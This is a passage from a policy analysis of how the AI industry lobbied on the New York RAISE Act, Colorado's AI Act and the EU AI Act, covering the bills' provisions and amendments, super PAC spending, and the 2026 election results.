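The June text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. It defined frontier models by the same thresholds as SB 1047. It also covered models that took more than $5 million of computing to make by distillation, which uses a large model to train a smaller one with similar abilities.

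The RAISE Act's strictest rule resembled one in the vetoed SB 1047. A developer could not release a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model committing crimes without human direction. Before release, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, put safeguards in place and record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It then had 72 hours to tell the state about any safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or the failure of a critical control. It had to report an incident even if no one had been hurt, as long as the incident showed that critical harm had become more likely.

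An earlier, tougher draft of the bill required yearly independent audits and based fines on a developer's computing budget and headcount. In May 2025 eight organisations, including Chamber of Progress, CCIA and the trade association NetChoice, objected to both provisions in a letter published as R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The text that passed a month later contained neither, so the industry had gained two of its demands before the bill reached Hochul.

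The groups also complained that developers would be liable for other people's misuse of their models. After the vote, NetChoice repeated the complaint in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B* (Hedger, 2025), which compared such liability to blaming a car manufacturer when a driver speeds. The bill was closer to blaming a manufacturer for faulty brakes, because it held a developer liable for someone else's act only if the developer's own conduct was a substantial factor in the harm, the harm was reasonably foreseeable, and a better design or safety protocol could have prevented it. Only the attorney general could sue under the act.

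### What Hochul's rewrite removed

A New York governor can hold a bill until the end of the year and then offer to sign it if legislators agree to pass "chapter amendments" afterwards. If they refuse, the governor may veto the bill. According to MultiState's *New York's AI safety bill faces uncertain fate*, these amendments range from technical adjustments to changes that seriously weaken a bill.

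On 9 December, Hochul proposed replacing the entire text of the bill with wording nearly identical to SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The sponsors had ten days to negotiate. Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat* quoted a person who had read the proposal and understood it as "Take it or leave it."

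The sponsors did win some concessions. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reported that they kept the 72-hour deadline, although Hochul had proposed California's 15 days, and required developers to report an incident as soon as they reasonably believe one has happened. Safety plans must describe "in detail" how a developer handles its risks. The sponsors also secured a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Gounardes introduced the amending bill on 8 January 2026, and Hochul signed it on 27 March. The table compares the June bill with the amended act, using the text that the New York State Senate (2026) published.

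| | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk is unreasonable | Not prohibited |
| Size of harm that counts | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion |
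| Theft of model weights | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Reportable only if it results in death or injury |
| Deadline for reporting | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 if there is imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Who receives reports | Attorney general and homeland security division | The new office, which can also make rules |

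The 72-hour deadline is weaker than it looks because it now applies to fewer events. San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the rewrite, described the change as a shift from early warning to documenting disasters. This is mostly right, though developers must still report some deception by a model before anyone is hurt, as they must in California.

Under the revenue test, a company that has raised billions from investors but sold little is exempt from most of the duties. It must still report incidents if it has trained a frontier model, but the act fines only large developers for failing to report. Hochul's text also dropped the distillation rule, which the sponsors had written with the Chinese developer DeepSeek in mind. One of Lapowsky's sources complained that this "let China off the hook". The change may matter less than the source thought, because even with the rule, the June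 bill covered only developers that had spent $100 million training frontier models, and DeepSeek is known for training cheaply.

In other ways the amended act is stronger than the bill it replaced. Large developers must send the new office a quarterly summary of any catastrophic risk from models they use internally. They must also file a statement naming their main owners, renew it every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. The penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day. The power to make rules could matter more. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that California gave its agency no such broad power, and that the New York department has regulated cybersecurity for almost a decade. The office can demand further reports without asking the legislature, though a future governor could leave the power unused.

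### Which changes the industry had requested

Hochul wrote that the bill needed rewriting because it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Hedger had made much the same complaint six months earlier, calling terms such as "unreasonable risk" dangerously ambiguous. The rewrite removed the release ban that depended on that term.

Hochul's proposal most closely matched the request of Tech:NYC, a trade group that represents Google and Meta. The group first urged her to veto the bill, according to National Law Review. It later asked for a law more like California's, as Dayen reported in The American Prospect, and Hochul proposed one. When she signed the bill, Tech:NYC (2025) called the alignment with California "a positive step toward reducing patchwork policy".

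The industry didn't get everything it wanted. The law keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations, which the AI Alliance (2025) had criticized as arbitrary. NetChoice had argued that making companies describe their products' dangers violates their right to free speech, yet the final version requires more disclosure than the first. In one respect Hochul conceded more than the lobby wanted. Lapowsky's sources said that Tech:NYC preferred some of the RAISE Act's wording to California's, but Hochul ignored those preferences in her draft.

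Hochul's reasons are harder to establish. Tech:NYC and Ron Conway, a venture capitalist who opposed the bill, had held fundraisers for her re-election campaign. The American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, was texting New Yorkers against the bill and had spent over $300,000 that year opposing AI regulation in the state. Gounardes said he felt "a lot of pressure from the VC community" during the negotiations. But Bores had also co-hosted a fundraiser for Hochul, which raised almost $250,000. Dayen's sources suspected that she delayed her decision to collect from both sides. Her spokesperson said donations had no effect on government decisions.

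Hochul also had her own reasons to copy SB 53. Another Democratic governor had signed it without much political damage, and President Trump was about to issue an order against state AI laws, partly on the grounds that they conflicted with one another. The match with industry demands is therefore poor evidence of how much the companies' money influenced the outcome, though it is good evidence of what they gained.

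### How Leading the Future works

In the week of Hochul's proposal, the committee Think Big released its first advertisement against Bores. Think Big is part of Leading the Future, whose main donors are Marc Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future collects the money and passes it to Think Big, which spends on Democratic races, and American Mission, which spends on Republican ones. The same donors can therefore praise a Trump ally in Texas and attack a New Yorker over immigration raids under different names. A nonprofit arm, Build American AI, pays for issue advertising, including the $10 million campaign for a federal framework.

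The group raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News. It modelled itself on Fairshake, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency industry. Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on the 2024 congressional elections. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* reports that Fairshake spent $10 million attacking Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and $40 million helping to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who was sceptical of cryptocurrency. Fairshake supported the winner in 52 of the 61 races where it spent at least $100,000. Andreessen and Horowitz have donated to both groups, and Josh Vlasto is a strategist for both.

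Fairshake's advertisements seldom discussed cryptocurrency because few voters cared about it. Leading the Future had a stronger reason to avoid discussing AI, since many voters disliked it. American Mission spent nearly $750,000 on a Texas candidate, Chris Gober, whom its advertisements called a "MAGA warrior". The first advertisement against Bores did mention AI, warning that his law would "crush innovation". Later ones attacked him for his past work at Palantir, a data company with contracts with the immigration enforcement agency. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of its work for the agency. Joe Lonsdale, a Leading the Future donor, co-founded Palantir.

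A campaign of this kind is aimed at other politicians, who know who paid for the advertisements and why. It can't persuade voters to oppose AI regulation, because it barely mentions the subject. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours tougher rules, said members of both parties were "scared they're going to replicate that model."

### Public First and Anthropic's money

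Supporters of regulation responded with their own network, Public First, led by two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart. Carson called Leading the Future "the forcing function" for Public First's creation. Anthropic pledged $20 million in February 2026. By the summer, Public First Action, the network's advocacy arm, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News.

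Like Leading the Future, Public First is an advocacy group that funds affiliated super PACs and depends on a few donors with a commercial stake in the outcome. Anthropic, which had already publicly supported regulation, was now the largest known funder of the campaign for rules that would bind frontier developers like itself. Leading the Future could therefore easily answer the charge that Bores was the victim of corporate money, and its advertisements attacked him for the support he received from rival PACs.

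Meta separately put $20 million into a committee for state elections in California and $45 million into another committee focused on state elections, the American Technology Excellence Project. The combined $65 million is more than the about $54 million that Leading the Future spent on the midterms. State races are generally much cheaper than congressional ones, so the same money goes further. The binding laws on frontier models have also come from state legislatures so far.

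### The Bores primary

Bores was seeking the Democratic nomination for a safe seat in Manhattan, which Jerrold Nadler was giving up after more than 30 years in Congress. Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), in *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*, described the race as a proxy battle over how government should treat AI. Leading the Future spent roughly $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent $15 million for him. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire who has invested in Anthropic, pledged another $3.5 million to help him. AI-related committees spent over $27 million in total.

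Bores lost to Micah Lasher on 23 June 2026. Lasher won 39.1 per cent of the vote and Bores about 34 per cent, according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is "the Fight of Our Time"*. Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was a distant third.

Lasher was the favourite from the start, as Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* explains, so his win doesn't show that $8 million beat $15 million. He had worked for both Nadler and Hochul, and both endorsed him. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, gave at least $10 million to support him. Including that money, outside spending was about even, with roughly $18 million against Bores or for Lasher and $19 million for Bores. Bores finished five points behind a candidate the party establishment supported, and the attacks may have helped Bores, a little-known assemblyman, by making him famous.

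In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. Leading the Future issued a bland statement about its priorities and did not claim credit.

### The November results

Leading the Future supported 48 candidates for Congress in 2026, and 41 of them won, with two races still uncalled in the first days after the election. Public First supported 17, of whom ten won. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit gives these counts and estimates total spending of at least $54 million by Leading the Future and more than $63 million by Public First. The win rates of 85 and 59 per cent would suggest that the industry's network was much more effective.

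The groups' win rates mostly reflect which races they entered. Leading the Future supported Julia Letlow in Louisiana, Kurt Alme in Montana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, all Trump-endorsed Republicans seeking Senate seats in conservative states. A hypothetical group that supports 40 candidates who each have a 97 per cent chance of winning, and eight who each have an even chance, can expect about 43 winners out of 48 even if its money changes nothing. Donors sometimes choose safe candidates on purpose, because an easy winner may still be grateful, but those victories don't show electoral power. Public First also supported candidates in safe seats, including Scott Wiener, who won in San Francisco, where a Republican had no realistic chance.

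The few contested races are more informative. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler found in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that both networks had largely withdrawn from general elections after fighting each other in the primaries. Leading the Future's biggest exception was South Carolina, where it and a linked committee spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, trying to keep Senator Darline Graham in office. She lost to a Democrat in a state Trump had carried by 18 points. In Florida, Representative Jared Moskowitz won a close general election after the network had spent over $300,000 on him in the primary.

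Public First's clearest success may have been in North Carolina. It spent more than $1.6 million in the March primary supporting Representative Valerie Foushee, who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI and narrowly defeated a challenger from the left. In Colorado it backed Manny Rutinel, who helped write that state's AI law and won a swing district. But Democrats won nearly everywhere in November, so Rutinel might have won without Public First, and Graham would probably have lost whatever Leading the Future did. Foushee's and Bores's primaries are better tests because the national swing could not decide them. The safety network won Foushee's and lost Bores's.

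Winning candidates have not always kept to their backers' views. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails and said AI "could also destroy our kids". The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Others stayed closer to their backers, including Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support. He said he had concerns about AI but emphasised innovation and competitiveness.

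### Deterrence or backlash

Bores warned that the spending would scare other legislators away from regulating AI. The best evidence that it did is that Hochul weakened the bill in December 2025, the same week as the first attack advertisement. A person who had read her draft told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." This is one anonymous person's guess, and Hochul was not the super PAC's target, but she had an election the following year and could see what was happening to Bores.

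The backlash is easier to document among donors. Brockman gave Leading the Future $25 million early in 2026 and planned to give the same again, but he dropped the second donation after the Bores primary because so many OpenAI employees objected. In mid-October Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from it and said through a spokesperson that he would not donate again. Safety advocates, meanwhile, gave more. Leading the Future had begun the election cycle with $140 million in commitments and no organised opponent, but it was eventually outspent.

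Voters had turned against AI as well. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds said AI would do society more harm than good. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, and dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against technology companies. Alex Jacquez of Groundwork Collective, a progressive group, predicted that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue more than they feared pro-AI spending.

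Most of this backlash was against AI, not the super PACs. People were angry about electricity bills, data centres and cyberattacks, and would have been even if Leading the Future had never existed. An exit poll of opinions about AI also cannot show that those opinions decided anyone's vote. Even Sherrod Brown's return to the Senate, two years after Fairshake helped to remove him, has several explanations. He campaigned on unease about data centres, but he also ran in a very good year for Democrats. His victory does weaken the threat both super PACs relied on, that crossing the industry would end a politician's career.

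Deterrence is hard to observe because its main effect is that legislators don't introduce bills. New York's legislature was willing to oppose the industry on data centres. In the last week of its 2026 session, it passed a one-year moratorium on large ones by 102 votes to 39 in the Assembly and 44 to 16 in the Senate, according to O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026). But voting against a data centre is popular locally, and it takes less courage than sponsoring a frontier safety bill that few voters have heard of.

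Researchers could test whether the Bores campaign deterred legislators by comparing those who hope to run for Congress with those who don't. If it did, those with congressional ambitions should have stopped sponsoring frontier AI bills after 2025 while the others continued. Researchers could also compare the votes of members of Congress whom Leading the Future supported with those of similar members it ignored. They would need to account for what each member had said before the spending. Otherwise, Leading the Future would appear to have persuaded members it chose because they already agreed with it. The new Congress's votes on overriding state laws will provide the first data.

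The campaign against his co-sponsor did not deter Gounardes, at least. On 15 May 2026, while it was under way, he introduced a bill to have the new office set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, which neither New York's law nor California's does. LegiList's *S 10456* (2026) shows that the bill went no further than a Senate committee. A new legislature sits in January 2027, so he will have to reintroduce it and find colleagues willing to co-sponsor it.

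## Colorado: a law passed, delayed and replaced before it took effect

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act (Senate Bill 24-205) in May 2024 and on the same day asked legislators to improve it. Two years later, before the act had taken effect, he signed a replacement that dropped its central duty.

The act dealt with discrimination by the software that companies use to choose employees, borrowers and tenants. It was not a safety law like SB 53 or the RAISE Act, and it had no training-compute threshold and didn't mention biological weapons or models escaping control. Its history shows how opponents can undo a law after a governor signs it. Because nobody ever had to follow the act, it provides no evidence on whether such rules reduce harm. It is also weaker evidence of how frontier developers fight rules aimed at them alone.

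### What the 2024 act required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI that made, or was a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It put duties on developers, which make such systems, and deployers, which use them. A company selling software that ranks job applicants would be a developer, and a factory using it to hire would be a deployer.

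Both had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. Because the definition included impact, a company could break the law without intending to discriminate. But if a company met the act's more specific requirements, the law would presume it had taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

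Most of those requirements fell on deployers. They had to run a risk-management programme and assess each system's impact every year. They also had to tell people before AI helped make a decision about them, explain unfavourable decisions, correct wrong data and hear appeals. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip the programme and the assessments if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data, but they still had to give people notices, explanations and appeals. Only the attorney general could enforce the act.

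### Signed "with reservations"

The bill went from introduction to final passage in four weeks, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), and the House approved it 41 to 22. The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, complained to Governor Polis that legislators had rushed. It said the bill's definition of AI could describe all software, and predicted that people would appeal any decision they disliked because they could not know whether an algorithm had discriminated against them. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that a local AI interest group with over 1,400 members also opposed the bill.

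Polis, a former entrepreneur, agreed with much of this. Pluribus News quotes his complaint that the act "creates a complex compliance regime" with only narrow exceptions for small deployers. He also objected that state laws like this one create a patchwork of rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) and R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* (2024) both remarked that his signing statement sounded more like a veto. He signed anyway because the duties would not begin until 1 February 2026, which he said left "ample time" for improvements.

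One technology company, Workday, which sells software for managing employees, congratulated Polis and called the act a critical first step, but said it could be improved. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, said the bill originated in model legislation written by "an HR tech company". Workday said it had worked with lawmakers in Connecticut, whose bill influenced Colorado's, but not in Colorado. Scherer disliked the bill's weak enforcement and broad exemptions, but thought it was as good as he could hope for.

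A week after the signing, a coalition of trade groups told Polis in a letter that legislators had left the "overwhelming majority" of its concerns unaddressed. AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), as the letter is titled, warned of harm to "businesses large and small". In June, 20 months before the act was due to take effect, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's main Senate sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, publicly promised to revise the act, which Weiser would be responsible for enforcing. The three men wanted to spare small companies that only used other firms' software, and to rely less on disclosure in advance and more on investigation afterwards.

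### The failed amendments and the delay

Rodriguez introduced his revision on 28 April 2025, nine days before the legislature was due to adjourn. It would have removed the duty of reasonable care, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025). On 5 May he told a Senate committee that being first in the nation did not mean Colorado had got everything right, but that he could not get consensus, Colorado Politics (2025) reported. The committee rejected an amendment to delay the act until January 2027, then killed the bill by five votes to two. Rodriguez himself made the motion, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Vote Summary* (2025).

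The next night, House Democrats tried to attach the same delay to another bill. They had to finish one stage of debate by midnight, but Representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the original act and preferred a shorter delay, was still discussing an amendment when the deadline passed. Afterwards she complained that AI executives had started calling legislators only after Rodriguez killed his bill, according to The Sum & Substance's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025). The executives may have assumed that someone else would fix the law.

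The act had survived because legislators could not agree on how to change it. That August, Polis called them back to fill a $750 million hole in the state budget and added the AI act to the agenda. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that agreement on the act's text had proved impossible for almost two years. Legislators settled for delaying the start date to 30 June 2026, which gave opponents another regular session to change the act.

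### The lawsuits

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act on 9 April 2026. It argued that an AI model is protected expression, according to LexisNexis' *Trump Administration's Challenge to CO's AI Law & More* (2026). In an executive order in December 2025, Trump had told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and on 24 April the department moved to join xAI's case. PPC Land (2026) described this move as the federal government's first direct intervention in a lawsuit against a state AI law.

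The department relied on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It claimed that the act would force companies to discriminate by requiring them to prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups. It also objected that the act allowed companies to use AI to widen a pool of applicants for the sake of diversity. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on 27 April. Weiser, the defendant, confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer while the state prepared to replace it, according to Lowenstein Sandler (2026).

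The equal-protection claim does not obviously apply to SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because neither regulates how a model treats different groups. The free-speech claim could matter more to safety law, because a court that treats models as expression might also be sceptical of rules on what developers must disclose about them.

The lawsuits made it riskier to leave the old act in place, but they came too late to explain why legislators abandoned the act's main duty, which Rodriguez had proposed removing a year before xAI sued. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) traces the replacement to a bipartisan committee's report and says the state created the committee because of mounting concern about overregulation. Its examples of that concern include the Trump administration's campaign against state laws and a European agreement of May 2026 to delay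 the EU's AI Act. The European agreement can hardly have prompted the committee, since legislators introduced the committee's proposals on 1 May.

### The old duties and the new

Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, less than seven weeks before the old act was due to take effect. Rodriguez sponsored both laws, and the original House sponsors, Titone and Manny Rutinel, also backed the replacement. The table compares the 2024 text with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

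| | 2024 act | 2026 act, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | AI that is a substantial factor in a consequential decision | Technology that processes personal data and materially influences such a decision, except in legal services |
| Preventing discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | No duty beyond existing anti-discrimination law |
| Risk-management programme | Required of deployers | Not required |
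| Impact assessment | Yearly, and after major changes | Not required |
| What developers tell deployers | Uses, limits, training data, and how they tested for discrimination | Uses, limits and training data |
| Notice before a decision | Directly to the person, where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explaining an unfavourable decision | Main reasons, the AI's part and the data used | The AI's part, within 30 days; details of the data on request |
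| Correcting wrong data | Required | Required |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Reporting discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | Not required |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Required unless obvious | No general duty |
| Deployers with under 50 staff | Exempt from some duties, on conditions | No exemption |
| Chance to fix a violation | A defence for companies that find and fix problems themselves and follow a recognised risk framework | Usually 60 days after a warning, until 2030 |

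The new act is stricter in a few places. Human review now requires a trained reviewer who has the power to overturn the decision and does not simply default to the software's output. Developers and deployers can no longer use contracts to make each other pay for their own discrimination. The act also removed conditional exemptions for some federally regulated bodies, which, according to Mondaq (2026), brought many more of them under the law.

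### Who got what they wanted

Technology firms got rid of the reasonable-care duty and the reports to the attorney general. The new act does not cover developers of general chatbots if nobody markets or sets up the product for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids using it for them. Small businesses lost their exemption, but it had mainly spared them the programme and the assessments, which no longer apply to anyone. Small businesses still have to give notices and offer human review.

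The replacement act also added accommodations for health bodies, schools, insurers and lenders (Holland & Knight, 2026). Hospitals and other bodies covered by federal health-privacy law are exempt from most of the act, except when they make employment decisions. They must still give patients a general notice that they use the technology the act covers, and must tell people more when software decides who gets financial help. Schools can use their existing procedures for student records. Lenders can use the notice that federal law already requires them to send to rejected borrowers, if it also covers what Colorado requires.

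These provisions suggest that legislators accepted the argument that hospitals and schools were already subject to other rules and shouldn't have to do the same work twice, which is more specific than the general complaint about innovation. They don't prove that hospitals or schools lobbied for the provisions.

### What Colorado lost and what it fixed

For supporters of the 2024 act, the greatest loss is its focus on preventing discrimination. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, notes that legislators repealed significant portions of the law and delayed it again. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) confirms that the new act ends the affirmative duty to prevent discrimination. Companies that discriminate still break other laws, but someone has to detect the discrimination before those laws can be enforced. A rejected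 applicant sees one rejection, and discrimination by software usually shows up only when hundreds of decisions are compared. Impact assessments would have made deployers look for such patterns, which the new notices cannot reveal.

Critics think the legislature removed paperwork and kept the useful rights. Morrison Foerster (2026) called the new regime "lighter-touch" but noted that it still applies broadly. The new definitions are clearer, and a company no longer needs a compliance programme just because one piece of software helps it sort applications. But the technology association's complaint about appeals still partly applies, because people can ask for review of any adverse outcome, even if they don't suspect discrimination.

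The critics are right that the old act required a lot of ordinary employers. Its assessments might also have achieved little, since deployers would have written their own and kept them on file unless the attorney general asked for them. Still, their removal is a real loss, because the new act provides no cheaper way to detect discrimination across many decisions.

### Why the act was easy to undo

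The long wait before the law took effect did the most damage. It gave legislators two regular sessions and a special session to reconsider the law. Opponents could cite predicted costs, but supporters could not yet cite anyone the law had helped, such as an applicant who had won a job on appeal. California's SB 53, by contrast, took effect about three months after it was signed. But an earlier start date might have kept Colorado's bill from becoming law in 2024. Polis had said the delay made him comfortable with the bill, and a similar bill in Connecticut had failed after the governor there threatened a veto.

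Colorado's act also imposed costs on lenders, employers and landlords across the state, whereas frontier laws burden a handful of rich companies. Each of these organisations had a modest stake, but they already belonged to trade associations that could lobby for them, and legislators would have heard from businesses in their own districts. The people the act protected were not organised in the same way, and many would never learn that software had treated them unfairly. A frontier safety law with a high threshold avoids most of this local opposition, although its opponents have more money.

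Polis's doubts kept the act's future unsettled. He put it on the special session's agenda and also weakened the case for having any state law. In 2025, when a U.S. House committee proposed a moratorium on state AI regulation, his office told the Reason Foundation that a strong national policy superseding state law would be best. Newsom, by contrast, insisted when he vetoed SB 1047 that California should still act.

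Finally, no agency or industry had begun to depend on the act. It allowed the attorney general to write rules but didn't require him to, and it came with no money for enforcement. Deployers could assess their own systems instead of hiring outsiders, so assessors had little guaranteed business to defend. The new act requires rules by 1 January 2027, the day it takes effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that xAI's lawsuit could still delay that date. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to carry out the new act in its first budget year, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee.

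## The European Union: lobbying before and after the AI Act

Like Colorado, the European Union postponed rules on AI in hiring and lending before they took effect. But it kept its rules for frontier developers on schedule, although companies and the US government had lobbied against those too.

The EU's AI Act has two main parts. One covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a medical device. The other covers general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. The strictest rules for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", roughly the Act's term for frontier models. The European Commission proposes EU laws, and the Parliament and the Council (which represents national governments) amend and pass them. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024.

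### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

The Commission's proposal, written before ChatGPT existed, hardly mentioned general-purpose models. In 2022 legislators considered classing some of them as high-risk, which would have brought duties such as traceability and human oversight. That June, three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels. The employees worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, according to the Commission's record of the meeting, which Perrigo obtained through a freedom of information request (*OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, 2023).

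In September OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, was not high-risk in itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. The company asked legislators to drop an amendment covering systems whose text or images a person might mistake for human work, and said labelling AI content would be enough. It wanted to exclude modest uses in employment and education, such as drafting a job description or exam questions for a person to check. It also wanted to make urgent safety updates without waiting for officials to reassess the model.

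The version of the Act that Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment, and legislators had added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions. "They got what they asked for," Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a civil-liberties network, told Perrigo. Her description of the text is fair, but Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the burden on companies that choose a high-risk use, so OpenAI's influence is hard to separate from theirs. Parliament also gave developers of "foundation models" new duties, including risk assessments. OpenAI said it supported the new category. A month before the vote, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, but he soon withdrew the warning.

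### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and their governments

The strongest resistance to those new duties came from European governments. In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper proposing "mandatory self-regulation" for foundation models. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish basic facts about their models, and would face no penalties at first. The three governments wanted the law to regulate how people used AI, not the models themselves, as Microsoft and Google had suggested the year before.

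France and Germany each had a company to protect. Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that April, had released its first open model in September. Its adviser Cédric O was a former French digital minister. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, points out that he was also a shareholder. In an AFP report republished by TechCentral.ie, the political scientist Charles Thibout pointed to close ties between Mistral's co-founder Arthur Mensch and President Emmanuel Macron. Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, had just announced funding of about $500 million from backers including SAP and Bosch, and it too urged its government to oppose the duties. Both companies could argue that binding rules would hurt Europe's few challengers more than the American leaders. Three months later Microsoft invested in Mistral, which made this argument look less like a defence of European independence.

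Negotiators reached a deal in December. The three governments failed to make the duties voluntary, but the deal applied the heaviest ones to far fewer models than Parliament had wanted. Developers of general-purpose models have to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of free, open models are exempt from the first two duties.

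If a model has systemic risk, its developer must also test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. By outside estimates in late 2023, almost no models exceeded the Act's threshold except GPT-4 and possibly Google's Gemini, so the heaviest duties did not initially apply to either European company.

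### The Code of Practice

The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which developers may sign and follow to show that they comply. The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and almost 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil-society groups took part. Model developers had their own workshops with the lead drafters, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. The drafters published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final Code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late.

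Companies also lobbied officials directly. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports that technology companies declared 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of Parliament in the first half of 2025, about three per working day. AI regulation and the Code were frequent subjects. These figures come from an analysis of the EU's transparency register by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The industry had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists in Brussels, up from 699 in 2023, and 437 of them held passes to the Parliament. It spent €151 million a year on lobbying, a third more than in 2023, and Meta alone spent over €10 million. Companies declare these sums themselves, and the totals cover all digital policy, so the amount spent on the Code is unknown.

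The Code's first draft listed six systemic risks. Developers now have to assess four in every case: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Large-scale discrimination is no longer one of the risks they must always assess. Developers must consider risks to fundamental rights when looking for further dangers, but can conclude that a model poses no such risks. Birhane and colleagues write that the drafters diluted the Code at each stage until human-rights protections became optional.

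The drafters weakened external evaluation less. Earlier drafts asked outside evaluators to assess a developer's handling of systemic risk more broadly, while the final Code asks them to evaluate only the model. A developer can skip external evaluation if its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it searches for a qualified evaluator and finds none. The Code still goes further than the Act, which lets developers rely on internal testing. The criticism that the Code was diluted is therefore much more accurate for discrimination than for catastrophic risk.

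OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the Code, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He had a point, at least on external evaluation. Meta is still bound by the Act, however, and now has to show compliance in some other way. The Commission has said that signatories can expect "increased trust" when it enforces the law.

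### "Stop the clock"

A week before the drafters published the Code, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years, postponing the duties on both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. They argued mainly that the Act would make Europe less competitive. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had made competitiveness the EU's leading economic concern with a 2024 report on why Europe was falling behind. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause.

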